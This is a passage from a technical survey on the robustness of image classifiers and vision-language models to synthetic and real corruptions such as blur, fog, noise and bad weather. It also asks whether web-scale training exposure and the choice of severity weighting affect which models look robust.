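Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They call a distribution shift natural if nobody has modified the images to test robustness. Their main example is ImageNetV2, new photographs that some of them had helped collect by repeating the procedure used to build ImageNet's test set.

Standard accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, and most training methods meant to improve robustness made little difference. Among models trained with these methods or on extra data, effective robustness on synthetic corruptions correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Performance on some individual corruptions, such as Gaussian blur, predicted performance on natural shifts better than the average across corruptions did. But models trained on Gaussian blur had no substantial effective robustness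 on new datasets like ImageNetV2.

Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped with several natural shifts, but its effect was small and inconsistent. In the best case, it reduced the accuracy loss on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. One network trained on 300 million images had slightly negative effective robustness.

These results are good evidence that corruption training doesn't make a classifier robust to every kind of change. They are much weaker evidence about real blur or fog, because most of the natural test sets change what the photographs show, not how clear they are. ImageNetV2 has new examples of ImageNet's classes, ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes, and ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. There is little reason to expect training on blur to help a classifier recognise a sharp photograph of a chair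 in an unfamiliar room.

### Real blurry photographs

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) disputed the conclusion that robustness to synthetic corruptions does not transfer to real photographs in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They searched the photo site Flickr for ImageNet class names together with the word "blurry", and collected 1,000 photographs from 100 classes. The table compares errors on these photographs with average errors on ImageNet-C's four types of blur.

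| Model | Error on synthetic blur | Error on real blurry photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 65% | 58.7% |
| With speckle noise | 62% | 56.9% |
| With AugMix | 54% | 54.4% |
| With DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% |
| With DeepAugment and AugMix | 45% | 51.7% |
| With pretraining on ten times more labelled images | 59% | 54.8% |
| With adversarial training | 74% | 71.6% |
| ResNet-152, a larger network | 58% | 54.3% |

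Every method that reduced errors on synthetic blur also reduced them on real blur. DeepAugment with AugMix did best on both, although its error on clean ImageNet pictures was slightly higher than the ordinary network's (24.2% versus 23.9%). Better overall accuracy is therefore unlikely to explain its advantage on blurry photographs.

Data augmentation improved results by 20 points on synthetic blur but only 7 on real blur. A larger network gained 7 points on synthetic blur and 4.4 on real blur, so the synthetic scores exaggerated the advantage of data augmentation. It's harder to say what share of a gain carries over to real photographs, because the real blur may be stronger or weaker than the synthetic blur. According to *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, studies of real camera faults usually don't relate their severity levels to those of existing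 benchmarks.

None of these networks was trained on images blurred on purpose. AugMix and DeepAugment leave out ImageNet-C's corruptions, so the results show that training on varied alterations helps with real blur, but they leave open whether training on synthetic blur does.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested other shifts and concluded that the benefit of augmentation depends on the kind of shift. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet classes, DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the error rate from 63.9% to 53.2%. Augmentation helped much less with shopfronts in a new country. A classifier trained on North American shopfronts had an error rate of 27.2% on similar pictures and 56.7% on French ones. AugMix lowered the French error rate only to 55.4%, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%.

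A real change of camera does not necessarily cause a large loss of accuracy. Photographs from an older camera system raised the shopfront error only from 27.2% to 28.6%, so there was little for augmentation to correct. AugMix lowered the error to 28.0%.

The two groups' results conflict less than their conclusions do. In a later version of their paper, Taori and colleagues tested DeepAugment with AugMix on ImageNet-R and found an effective robustness of 11.2 points. Both sets of results fit the view that augmentation helps when a shift changes textures or fine image detail, and does little when it changes the places or objects in the pictures.

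### Corruptions that take depth into account

Synthetic corruptions might transfer better if they were more realistic. The programs behind ImageNet-C treat a photograph as a flat surface, but real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, use the distance $d(x)$ between the camera and the object at each pixel $x$. If $R(x)$ is the clean picture and $A$ is the light from the fog itself, the foggy picture is

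$$I(x)=R(x)\,t(x)+A\,\big(1-t(x)\big),\qquad t(x)=e^{-\beta d(x)},$$

where $t(x)$ is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera and $\beta$ now stands for the thickness of the fog. If 90% of the light from an object 10 metres away gets through, only $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, gets through from 100 metres.

Kar and colleagues' benchmark has 20 types of corruption, most of which use the scene's geometry. For example, motion blur is stronger on nearby objects, and focus blur leaves objects at some distances sharp. If a dataset does not include distances, they estimate them with another network.

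They tested whether training on flat corruptions prepares a model for these, using a network that predicts which way each visible surface faces. They trained it further on ImageNet-C's corruptions, and then on 3D versions of focus blur, camera motion and lighting. The table gives the average error, multiplied by 100.

| Test images | Before corruption training | After flat corruptions | After flat and 3D corruptions |
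|---|---|---|---|
| Flat corruptions | 6.43 | 5.78 | 5.32 |
| 3D corruptions | 6.13 | 5.94 | 5.42 |
| Focus blur made with After Effects | 7.84 | 6.50 | 4.94 |

Training on flat corruptions reduced the error on flat corruptions by 10% but on 3D corruptions by only 3%. It reduced the error on focus blur made with After Effects, a commercial program for realistic visual effects, by 17%. The gain was probably larger for focus blur because ImageNet-C includes a flat version of it, whereas the 3D benchmark also includes new kinds of change, such as added lights and shadows.

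Adding 3D corruptions to training helped on all three tests, including the one with 2D corruptions. But After Effects also generates its blur by computer, so these scores do not measure performance on real blur. On OASIS, a collection of ordinary photographs, corruption training made little difference. The average angular error was 24.42 before it, 23.67 after training on 2D corruptions and 24.65 after training on both kinds. Kar and colleagues also show sharper predictions on YouTube videos, but the videos have no correct answers to score the predictions against.

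### Photographs with controlled light and camera settings

A camera can introduce several changes at once. In low light, for example, it may raise its sensitivity, which makes the picture noisier. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024), Baek, Park and colleagues captured such effects by photographing 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room, with the ceiling lamps on and off. They took 202,000 photographs, varying the camera's sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. This dataset, ImageNet-ES, isolates image quality much better than ImageNet-V2 does, because the picture on the screen stays the same.

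They then trained a ResNet-50 further on 1,000 of the original pictures. In some versions, they replaced half of the training pictures with photographs of the screen, leaving out those too distorted to identify. The next table gives accuracy on 200 classes.

| Further training | Clean pictures | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped, resized and mirrored pictures | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
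| The same, with colour changes | 85.8% | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| The same, with colour changes, AugMix and DeepAugment | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Half real captures, without the digital alterations | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| Half real captures, with all the digital alterations | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

Adding AugMix and DeepAugment raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 5.7 points but lowered it on the real captures by 1.3 points. Training on real captures raised accuracy on other real captures by about six points. The test captures used different pictures and mostly different camera settings, but the same room and screen. Training on real captures was therefore similar to training on a corruption that is also in the test, and the gain might be smaller with a different camera in a different place.

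Baek and colleagues also report a result more favourable to augmentation. They tested a publicly available ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix on a much larger scale. Across 27 manual camera settings, it scored 61.4%, compared with 50.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50, and with automatic exposure it scored 53.3%, compared with 32.2%. They list this network as pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, which may explain part of the difference. The small loss in their other experiment may also be specific to training on only 1,000 pictures.

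Changing the camera settings had a larger effect than either kind of training. The ordinary ResNet-50 reached 80.1% with the best settings, which Baek and colleagues identified from the test results. In practice, a camera would have to find good settings without the correct labels, but this may still be easier than training a model to handle bad photographs.

A screen gives off its own light, unlike most objects. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) therefore introduced ImageNet-ES Diverse, with 192,000 photographs of objects that give off no light, taken under six lighting conditions. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) explains that these objects are printed pictures, so the dataset still doesn't show how light falls on a solid object. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* used the dataset to test a method for choosing camera settings, not data augmentation.

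### Smoke and blood in surgical video

Surgical robots can repeat movements precisely, so researchers can film almost the same scene with and without a corruption. In *SegSTRONG-C*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recorded a robot's movements over animal tissue and replayed them with smoke from a fog machine, fake blood or a dimmed camera light. In real operations, smoke appears where a heated tool touches tissue, so a model could learn to associate smoke with the tool's position, but in the replays the smoke's position doesn't depend on the tool's.

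Teams in a public challenge had to train a model on clean recordings to find the pixels belonging to surgical tools. They could add synthetic corruptions, and many chose ones that matched the three test conditions, which were blood, smoke and low light. One team imitated blood with red ellipses and smoke with a translucent overlay, and another used methods from ImageNet-C for smoke and low light.

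Ding and colleagues measured performance with the Dice score, which is 1 if the predicted and true regions match perfectly. It is similar to intersection over union (IoU) but gives partial matches a higher score, so a Dice score of 0.94 for one image corresponds to an IoU of about 0.89. The challenge winners averaged 0.9394 across the three real corruptions. Standard networks scored above 0.9 on clean recordings but did substantially worse on corrupted ones, despite training with AutoAugment.

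In follow-up experiments, Ding and colleagues found that simulating particular corruptions improved robustness both to those corruptions and overall, while making a network larger did not. The test used only three movement sequences from one laboratory, but it is direct evidence that even crude simulations can help with real smoke, blood and low light. Ding and colleagues caution that this approach works best when engineers know which corruptions to expect and can simulate them reasonably well.

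### Driving in bad weather

Driving is harder to test because nobody can replay the same street scene in different weather. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared models that label every pixel of a street scene, all trained on the same clear-weather dataset. They tested the models on ImageNet-C's corruptions and on real photographs taken in fog, rain and snow, and at night.

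Average performance on the synthetic corruptions correlated with performance on the real pictures at 0.759. The correlation was 0.867 between synthetic and real snow but only 0.349 between synthetic and real fog. Synthetic frost correlated more strongly with real fog, at 0.680. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy overall. But they did not control for accuracy in clear weather, so part of the correlation may exist because better models do better on both tests. The study also doesn't show whether training on synthetic snow would help with real snow.

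In *GRAPE-Bench*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can answer questions about videos, on 30,924 questions about synthetically corrupted videos. The videos included driving scenes with artificial rain, snow, fog and darkness, and everyday scenes with blur, poor exposure and other damage. They then tested the model on 1,716 questions about 572 real driving videos.

Accuracy rose from 76.7% to 81.1%, averaged over three training runs. It rose by 5.5 points in rain, 4.5 at night, 4.1 in snow and 2.8 in fog. This brought the model close to a version three times its size, which scored 82.2% without the extra training.

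Some of the gain may come from practice with the questions rather than with the corruptions. On the two easier question levels, most of the improvement came within about the first 3,000 training questions. Training another copy of the model on clean versions of the same videos would show how much the corruptions contributed.

The synthetic and real tests also ranked models differently. Gemma 4-31B beat Cosmos-Reason2-32B by 3.4 to 7.0 points in each of the four synthetic driving conditions, but trailed it by 5.2 to 7.4 points in the corresponding real ones. The two tests use different scenes and questions, and the real videos have no clean versions, so artificial weather may not have caused the reversal.

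A comparison of training settings gives clearer evidence that scores on synthetic corruptions can be misleading, because it uses the same model and tests for every setting. The learning rate in the table controls how much each training step changes the model.

| Learning rate | Passes through the training data | Accuracy on synthetic corruptions | Accuracy on real videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | Half | 85.7% | 77.8% |
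| 0.0003 | Two | 87.4% | 75.0% |
| 0.00001 | Two | 87.3% | 81.8% |

At the higher learning rate, longer training improved the synthetic score but left the model worse on real videos than before any extra training. At the lower rate, the model reached almost the same synthetic score and did 6.8 points better on real videos. He and colleagues suggest that the first model had overfitted to the synthetic corruptions. Choosing between the two by synthetic score would have selected the one that did worse on real videos, so keeping some real footage of bad weather for choosing the training settings, separate from the footage for the final test, can help.

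## Are benchmark corruptions still new to models trained on web images?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the training images and knew which corruptions a model had seen. They rarely know this for models trained on hundreds of millions of web images. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is one of the best known of these models. It learns to match images with captions, and can then classify an image by choosing the class name that fits it best.

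A classifier trained on ImageNet's mostly clean photographs has generalised if it recognises a dog through heavy noise. But a web-trained model may have trained on thousands of noisy pictures, so its high score on ImageNet-C could come from generalisation, exposure or both.

The clearest evidence that exposure matters comes from experiments with drawings and paintings. For blur and noise, the evidence is more indirect.

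### How familiar are ImageNet-C's corruptions?

Li and colleagues created LAION-C because they think ImageNet-C no longer tests generalisation in web-trained models. They compared both benchmarks with LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, and offered three kinds of evidence that ImageNet-C is closer to this collection than LAION-C is.

A search of LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related ideas easily found pictures with similar damage, but it doesn't show how many there are. LAION-400M would contain 4,000 pictures with heavy noise if they made up one in 100,000, and four million if they made up one in 100. *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems* (2020) points out that people tend to share pictures they think are good enough, so badly damaged photographs may be fairly rare.

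Even a small share of corrupted images in the training data might be enough to improve robustness. It was enough for impulse noise in the experiments by Mintun and colleagues, but rare corruptions did little for most models in RobustCLEVR.

Li and colleagues also take difficulty as a sign that LAION-C is newer to models than ImageNet-C, because models did much better on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C than on LAION-C. They accept that a high score could instead mean that a model generalises well. But the comparison is supposed to test whether models generalise well, so using difficulty to measure novelty is circular.

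LAION-C was also designed to be hard. Li and colleagues started with a larger pool of distortions and chose those that were challenging enough, since current models did well on the simpler ones. They then set the highest intensity of each so that either people or a medium-sized vision transformer would do no better than chance.

In LAION-C, a distortion's difficulty does not always match its novelty. Brightening and darkening alternate squares is as artificial as the other distortions, yet one CLIP model recognised 98.6% of pictures altered this way. Pictures covered in stickers stayed hard even for the network that Li and colleagues trained on them.

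*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, which grades distortions by human performance, avoids this confusion by defining OOD without reference to training data. It converts each accuracy $p$ to $\ell=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and scores a distortion by

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar \ell_{\text{distorted}}-\bar \ell_{\text{clean}}}{s_{\text{clean}}},$$

where the bars denote averages over participants and $s_{\text{clean}}$ is the standard deviation on clean pictures. A score of −3 means that average performance on the distorted pictures is three of these standard deviations lower. This puts blur and noise on a common scale of difficulty, but cannot show whether a model has seen either before.

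The third piece of evidence is a distance between collections of images. A network turns every picture into a list of features, and the Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the averages $\mu$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma$ of the features in two collections:

$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

Li and colleagues found a distance of about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C, and about 70 between LAION and LAION-C. But they computed these distances from a CLIP network's features. If that network is robust to noise, it gives a noisy picture nearly the same features as a clean one, and ImageNet-C would seem close to LAION even if LAION contained very little noise. The distance therefore partly measures the network's robustness, as the difficulty comparison does.

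This measure can also miss a small group of similar pictures, as can the distance between averages that Mintun and colleagues rejected. Some of the distance may come from differences in what the pictures show, so the distance between LAION and clean ImageNet photographs would be a useful baseline.

LAION-C is still probably newer to web-trained models than ImageNet-C, because few people post photographs rebuilt from bent vertical lines. It is much less certain how much ImageNet-C scores have risen because of exposure. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the two benchmarks put about 83% of pairs of models in the same order (a Kendall rank correlation of 0.66). If ImageNet-C scores reflected only exposure, they should not predict performance on LAION-C's much stranger distortions so well, although a generally better model may simply do better on both.

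### People and models on LAION-C

Li and colleagues tested 58 models and 19 people. The participants saw each distorted picture for 2.5 seconds, then chose one of 16 classes. The table compares the participants with a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet and with EVA-Giant, a large vision transformer that had the highest overall score.

| Distortion | ResNet-50 | EVA-Giant | Average person | Best person |
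|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 28.0% | 48.8% | 50.8% | 58.0% |
| Vertical lines | 18.8% | 53.6% | 43.6% | 55.3% |
| Glitched | 20.8% | 70.8% | 71.0% | 78.7% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 23.4% | 97.2% | 53.1% | 63.4% |
| Geometric shapes | 21.2% | 81.0% | 34.3% | 40.4% |
| Stickers | 7.0% | 53.4% | 29.1% | 35.7% |
| Average | 19.9% | 67.5% | 47.0% | 55.2% |

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024, scored 54.1% and 50.2% on a sample of the pictures, both above the average person's score.

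In 2018, people clearly outperformed classifiers on most distortions. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat the best human observers. EVA-Giant outscored the best people overall, doing better on the checkerboard, shapes and stickers but worse on the other three distortions. Another EVA model came within half a point of the best person on glitched pictures and was ahead by about three points on vertical lines.

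Some models may do well by using cues that people ignore. At the highest intensity, stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that some models identify it from the background. Models and people also tended to make mistakes on different pictures. No model scored much above 0.4 on a scale where 1 means it failed on exactly the same pictures as people and 0 means it agreed with them no more than chance would predict.

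The high scores are good evidence that some models can handle very unusual pictures, but web training may not be the reason. A medium-sized vision transformer trained on a larger version of ImageNet scored 47.1%, while one of similar size first trained on LAION scored 36.4%. The second model divides pictures into larger patches, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data.

### Removing familiar pictures from the training set

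A more direct way to measure the effect of exposure is to retrain the model without the familiar pictures. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) did this for ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white sketches of ImageNet's classes. About 3.1% of the sketches had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set.

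They measured the similarity $s$ of two pictures by comparing their CLIP features. For each test picture $t_i$, they found the most similar picture in a training set $D$:

$$s_i(D)=\max_{x\in D}s(t_i,x).$$

CLIP classified 35% of sketches correctly when LAION contained no very similar image, and up to 69% when LAION contained a near-copy. This correlation does not prove that the similar images helped, because common objects might be both easier to recognise and more frequent on the web.

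Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore removed every LAION picture that was more similar to a sketch than any ImageNet picture was. For example, if the closest ImageNet picture to a sketch of a dog had a similarity of 0.6, they removed all LAION pictures with a similarity above 0.6 to that sketch. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million pictures. A new CLIP model trained on the rest had an accuracy of 44.8% on the sketches, compared with 50.2% without the removal. ImageNet-trained models that are equally accurate on ordinary photographs would typically score about 14%, so near-copies explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

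But the new training set still contained many other sketches. A sketch of a cat could teach the model about sketches in general and so help it recognise a sketched dog. In a follow-up paper, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tried to remove all renditions, such as drawings, paintings and graphics. They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand and used most of them to train programs that separate renditions from natural photographs.

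At least 7.9% of the pictures in a deduplicated LAION collection, about 16 million, were renditions. Renditions also made up at least 6.4% of a 2023 training set from which the earlier study had removed the pictures most similar to six test sets, and at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained CLIP models on 57 million pictures each. They tested the models on several sets of photographs and renditions, after removing pictures that belonged to the wrong group.

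| Training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random LAION pictures | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Models trained without renditions were less than half as accurate on renditions, but about as accurate on photographs. The training sets being compared were the same size, so having fewer pictures did not cause the drop. The drop was proportionally similar for models trained on between 4 million and 57 million pictures.

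The two studies are consistent if CLIP learns about a style from images of many different subjects. Most of those images stay in the training data when only the closest matches are removed, but not when the whole style is. The same could be true of corruptions. A model might learn to handle noise from noisy pictures of cats and cars, and then recognise a dog in a noisy picture without having seen a noisy picture of a dog before.

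Whether exposure matters as much for corruptions is still an open question. A slightly blurred photograph is much more like a clean one than a sketch is, so a model may need less practice with it. To find out, researchers could remove blurred pictures from a web collection, train one model on the rest and another on an equally large random sample of the full collection, and test both on blurred images. They would have to decide how much blur counts, since nearly every photograph is slightly out of focus somewhere. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their findings to hold for other kinds of images, but warn that some kinds will be hard to define precisely enough for a program to sort.

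### Recent tests disagree about robustness

Researchers have also tested vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, describe these models as "fairly robust" to many common corruptions, "presumably" because their training data contain so many. They did not test this explanation. They chose noise, blur and snow for their experiment because these affect the models more. On a simple object recognition task, LLaVA-NEXT's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 87.3%. BLIP-2's accuracy barely changed, from 38.0% to 38.2%, but it was already low without the corruptions.

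Two studies disagree about how much JPEG compression harms vision-language models. *Evaluating Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Noisy Conditions* (Velayuthan and Tavakkoli, 2025) reports that compression and motion blur "dramatically degrade" performance. But in *VLM-RobustBench*, strong JPEG compression lowered the Qwen3-VL models' scores by only 0.3 percentage points on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures. The studies used different models and tasks, and a model may pick the right option from a compressed picture even if it would describe the picture less accurately.

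Familiarity alone is a poor guide to which corruptions will cause trouble. The web is full of JPEG files, which could explain the small JPEG loss, but enlarged pictures are common online too, and the same models lost 28.7 points under strong upsampling, which enlarges a picture by estimating new pixels. Nine models lost an average of 8.1 points under mild glass blur, more than under most other corruptions at high severity. *VLM-RobustBench* suggests that upsampling and glass blur disturb the small patches that vision transformers divide a picture into.

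A small loss can also mean that a model hardly needed the picture. On MMBench, average accuracy was about 88% with clean pictures and 41% with no picture at all. On MMMU-Pro, a set of harder questions from academic subjects, it was about 36% with pictures and 24% without, so even a corruption that made the pictures useless would cost only about 12 points. *VLM-RobustBench* therefore divides the loss from a corruption by the benefit of having the picture:

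$$\text{relative corruption error}=\frac{\text{clean accuracy}-\text{corrupted accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}-\text{accuracy without the picture}}.$$

By this measure, strong upsampling removed about 66% of the benefit of the pictures on MMBench.

The choice of measure also matters for image encoders. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls six CLIP and DINOv2 models "generally non-robust" to nine common changes, such as compression, blur and fog. Its main measure is the radius of the smallest ball containing the features of a picture and its altered versions. The radius is 0 if the features never change and at most 1. Under JPEG compression, it averaged 0.084 for one CLIP model and 0.038 for a DINOv2 model of the same size.

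Features can move without changing the predicted label, and the losses in ImageNet accuracy were modest. A CLIP classifier started at 68.4% and lost between 1.1 and 9.4 points, depending on the type of change. A classifier based on DINOv2 started at 86.6% and lost between 0.2 and 4.4 points. These figures average over different strengths of change, including mild ones, so the losses on badly damaged pictures may be larger. Liu and colleagues found that larger feature movements went with lower accuracy, so the radius is informative. Still, a user who only needs the right label might reasonably call these models fairly robust.

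Small tests add little evidence. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, blurred 100 images on which two compact models had both answered correctly. Each model's accuracy fell by three points.

Recognising an object despite blur is also different from recognising the blur. *DistortBench* (Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar, 2026) tested 18 vision-language models with four-choice questions about the type and severity of a distortion. The best model got 61.9% right, slightly more than the average human participant (60.2%) but less than a majority vote of the participants (65.7%). Goyal and colleagues still call this a major weakness of current models. A model that scores low on this test may still handle corrupted pictures well, since a classifier that ignored blur completely could not name it. However, Chandhok and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that were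 better at identifying a change to a picture also tended to be more robust to it.

None of these studies controlled what the models saw in training, so they show how well the models perform but not whether exposure to corrupted images is the reason.

### Testing for use and testing for generalisation

A car maker that needs its model to work in fog should still test it in fog, since any benefit from training on foggy web pictures is a real advantage for the car. The test should include the kinds of fog the car will drive through, in realistic proportions. It should also use new photographs, because the model might do well on existing ones just by having memorized them.

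To predict how the model will handle a condition the car maker did not think of, researchers need corruptions that were absent from training. Li and colleagues invented strange ones, such as stickers and mosaics. These can be used to test existing models, but success with them may not predict success with an unfamiliar camera fault. Mayilvahanan and colleagues instead controlled the training data. This allows tests with realistic images but requires training new models from scratch, which took several days per model even for a fairly small version of CLIP.

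Invented corruptions may not stay new. LAION-C is publicly available, so its images could end up in future training sets collected from the web. Li and colleagues ask researchers not to train on it except for analysis, but someone who collects images automatically may include it without noticing. If a developer does not disclose its training data, outsiders cannot easily check whether it contains LAION-C.

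## Does the way corruptions are sampled change which model looks robust?

A robustness score depends on how strong the test corruptions are and on which of them occur together. ImageNet-C gives its five severities equal weight and tests one corruption at a time. The same models can rank differently under other choices.

Drenkow and Unberath built RobustCLEVR partly to study whether the way corruptions are sampled changes which model looks robust. Two of their best models swapped ranks when the researchers replaced independent corruptions with linked ones. But the severity of the corruptions also changed, so the links may not be the reason.

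### Severity weights can decide the ranking

Suppose two classifiers have the following accuracy on foggy pictures.

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 75% | 65% | 50% | 30% | 60% |
| Model B | 72% | 70% | 66% | 60% | 52% | 64% |

Model B wins if all severities count equally. But suppose that light fog is much more common where the camera will be used, and that the five severities have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03. Model A's expected accuracy in fog is then

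$$0.5\times 80+0.25\times 75+0.15\times 65+0.07\times 50+0.03\times 30=72.9\%,$$

while Model B's is 69.2%, so Model A wins.

The better choice also depends on how harmful the mistakes are. With these probabilities, Model B becomes the better choice again if a mistake at severity 4 or 5 is more than 3.75 times as harmful as one in lighter fog.

The equal weights that Hendrycks and Dietterich use are a reasonable default when nobody knows how common each severity is. *DeepBench*, a tool from *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025), instead asks a language model to choose corruptions and their settings from a description of where a vision model will be used. This suits the test to the intended use, but the language model's choices can't replace measurements of how often each condition occurs.

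Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, found a reversal between two real networks. They measure the damage to each picture on a scale from 0, for an unchanged picture, to 1, for one that has lost all its visual information. If $a(v)$ is a network's accuracy at damage $v$, its score is the average over the whole scale:

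$$R=\int_0^1 a(v)\,dv.$$

ImageNet-C's images cover only 59% of this scale for brightness, 44% for Gaussian noise and 33% for motion blur. For Gaussian noise, almost none of the images have damage below 0.5.

The way corruptions were sampled changed which of two ResNet-50s looked more robust. One was trained only on Stylized-ImageNet, and the other was also trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures. The first was more accurate on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, but the second had higher average accuracy over the full scale.

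The range of damage tested also matters when comparing networks with people. Shen and colleagues showed people each picture for a fifth of a second. With Gaussian noise, the three best networks were more accurate than people only when the damage exceeded about 0.85, so a test with only very noisy pictures would have favoured the networks.

Weighting every level of damage equally is still a choice, since a real camera may rarely produce the highest levels. Shen and colleagues accept that other weights can suit particular uses, such as giving heavy snow more weight for a system in the Arctic.

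A worst-case score counts only the most damaging condition. On the MMBench questions in *VLM-RobustBench*, Molmo2-8B looks more robust than InternVL3.5-4B on average but less robust in the worst case. Corruptions removed an average of 4.4% of the benefit Molmo2-8B got from the pictures, compared with 7.7% for InternVL3.5-4B, but Molmo2-8B's worst-case loss was 33.9 percentage points, compared with 30.5.

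### The same severity number can mean different amounts of damage

Choosing sensible weights is harder if severity 3 means something different in every program. Becker and colleagues measured how much common corruption programs change pictures from COCO. Their measures included the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when the pixels are closer to the original, and LPIPS, which is higher when a neural network estimates that two pictures look more different.

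The next table compares two programs, both called "Gaussian blur". One is from the ImageNet-C family, and the other is from a set of distortions used with ARNIQA, a model that rates image quality.

| Severity | ImageNet-C PSNR | ImageNet-C LPIPS | ARNIQA PSNR | ARNIQA LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5 dB | 0.17 | 50.0 dB | 0.00 |
| 2 | 24.3 dB | 0.32 | 35.6 dB | 0.03 |
| 3 | 22.9 dB | 0.40 | 27.4 dB | 0.16 |
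| 4 | 21.9 dB | 0.46 | 24.2 dB | 0.30 |
| 5 | 20.8 dB | 0.54 | 21.3 dB | 0.49 |

Severity 4 in the ARNIQA set is about as strong as severity 2 in ImageNet-C, and severity 1 in the ARNIQA set has no measurable effect. A model tested with the ARNIQA blur could therefore look more robust only because the test was milder.

Even within one toolkit, a higher severity number can mean a smaller change to the image. In the ImageNet-C family, elastic distortion changes the image less at severity 3 (PSNR 18.7 dB, LPIPS 0.21) than at severity 2 (PSNR 12.8 dB, LPIPS 0.51).

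Becker and colleagues also sort corruptions by the stage at which they arise and by their main visible effect. The stages are the environment, the sensor and optics, the processing of the image, and its transfer through the system. The effects include noise, blur and changes in colour. Fog, for example, arises in the environment and is classed as a weather effect, while JPEG compression arises in processing and is classed as a compression effect. Combining stage and effect gives 12 groups.

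The two axes help separate corruptions that look alike. Defocus blur depends on the lens and the distance to the object, motion blur depends on movement during the exposure, and image-processing software can blur the whole picture evenly. A detector that handles one kind of blur may fail on another.

The first axis builds on the causal model by Drenkow and colleagues, but Becker and colleagues use "causal" only to describe the stage where a corruption originates. They say that they do not estimate causal effects or model interventions. Their labels can show that a detector does badly on corruptions from the sensor, but not how much better it would do with a different sensor.

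COCO-Degradation, built using the taxonomy, applies 59 corruption programs at five severities to 5,000 COCO images. Of these, 19 belong to the ImageNet-C family, 24 come from the ARNIQA set, and 16 imitate faults in cameras and their electronics. The main test used YOLOv10-m, a network that finds and labels objects.

At the same severity number, the ImageNet-C programs generally harmed detection more than the ARNIQA ones. Becker and colleagues attribute this to ImageNet-C being designed as a stress test, whereas the ARNIQA distortions are meant to span visible differences in quality. Part of the gap may also arise because five of the ARNIQA distortions, including colour shift and quantisation, produced no change that PSNR could measure at any severity, so they could hardly have harmed the detector.

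The camera faults sometimes caused abrupt failures unlike those caused by the other two sets. Their severity levels can also be uninformative. For example, the "broken sensor" fault has a PSNR of about 19.1 dB at all five levels.

Matching corruptions by PSNR or LPIPS would make severity numbers easier to compare, but some corruptions would still be harder for a model than others. In *VLM-RobustBench*, strong darkening lowered average accuracy on MMBench by only 1.6 points, while mild glass blur lowered it by 8.1.

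Another solution is to define severity by a baseline model's accuracy on the corrupted images. The CCC benchmark in *RDumb* (2023) combines pairs of corruptions and adjusts their strengths until that accuracy is close to 34%, 17% or 2%. This gives each level a clear meaning, but a corruption that is hard for the baseline may be easy for another model.

### Independent corruptions in RobustCLEVR

RobustCLEVR draws corruption severity from a continuous range instead of five levels. In the first three experiments, Drenkow and Unberath generated 10,000 new scenes for each test set. All six object-centric models had trained on clean scenes. The mIoU scores below are percentages.

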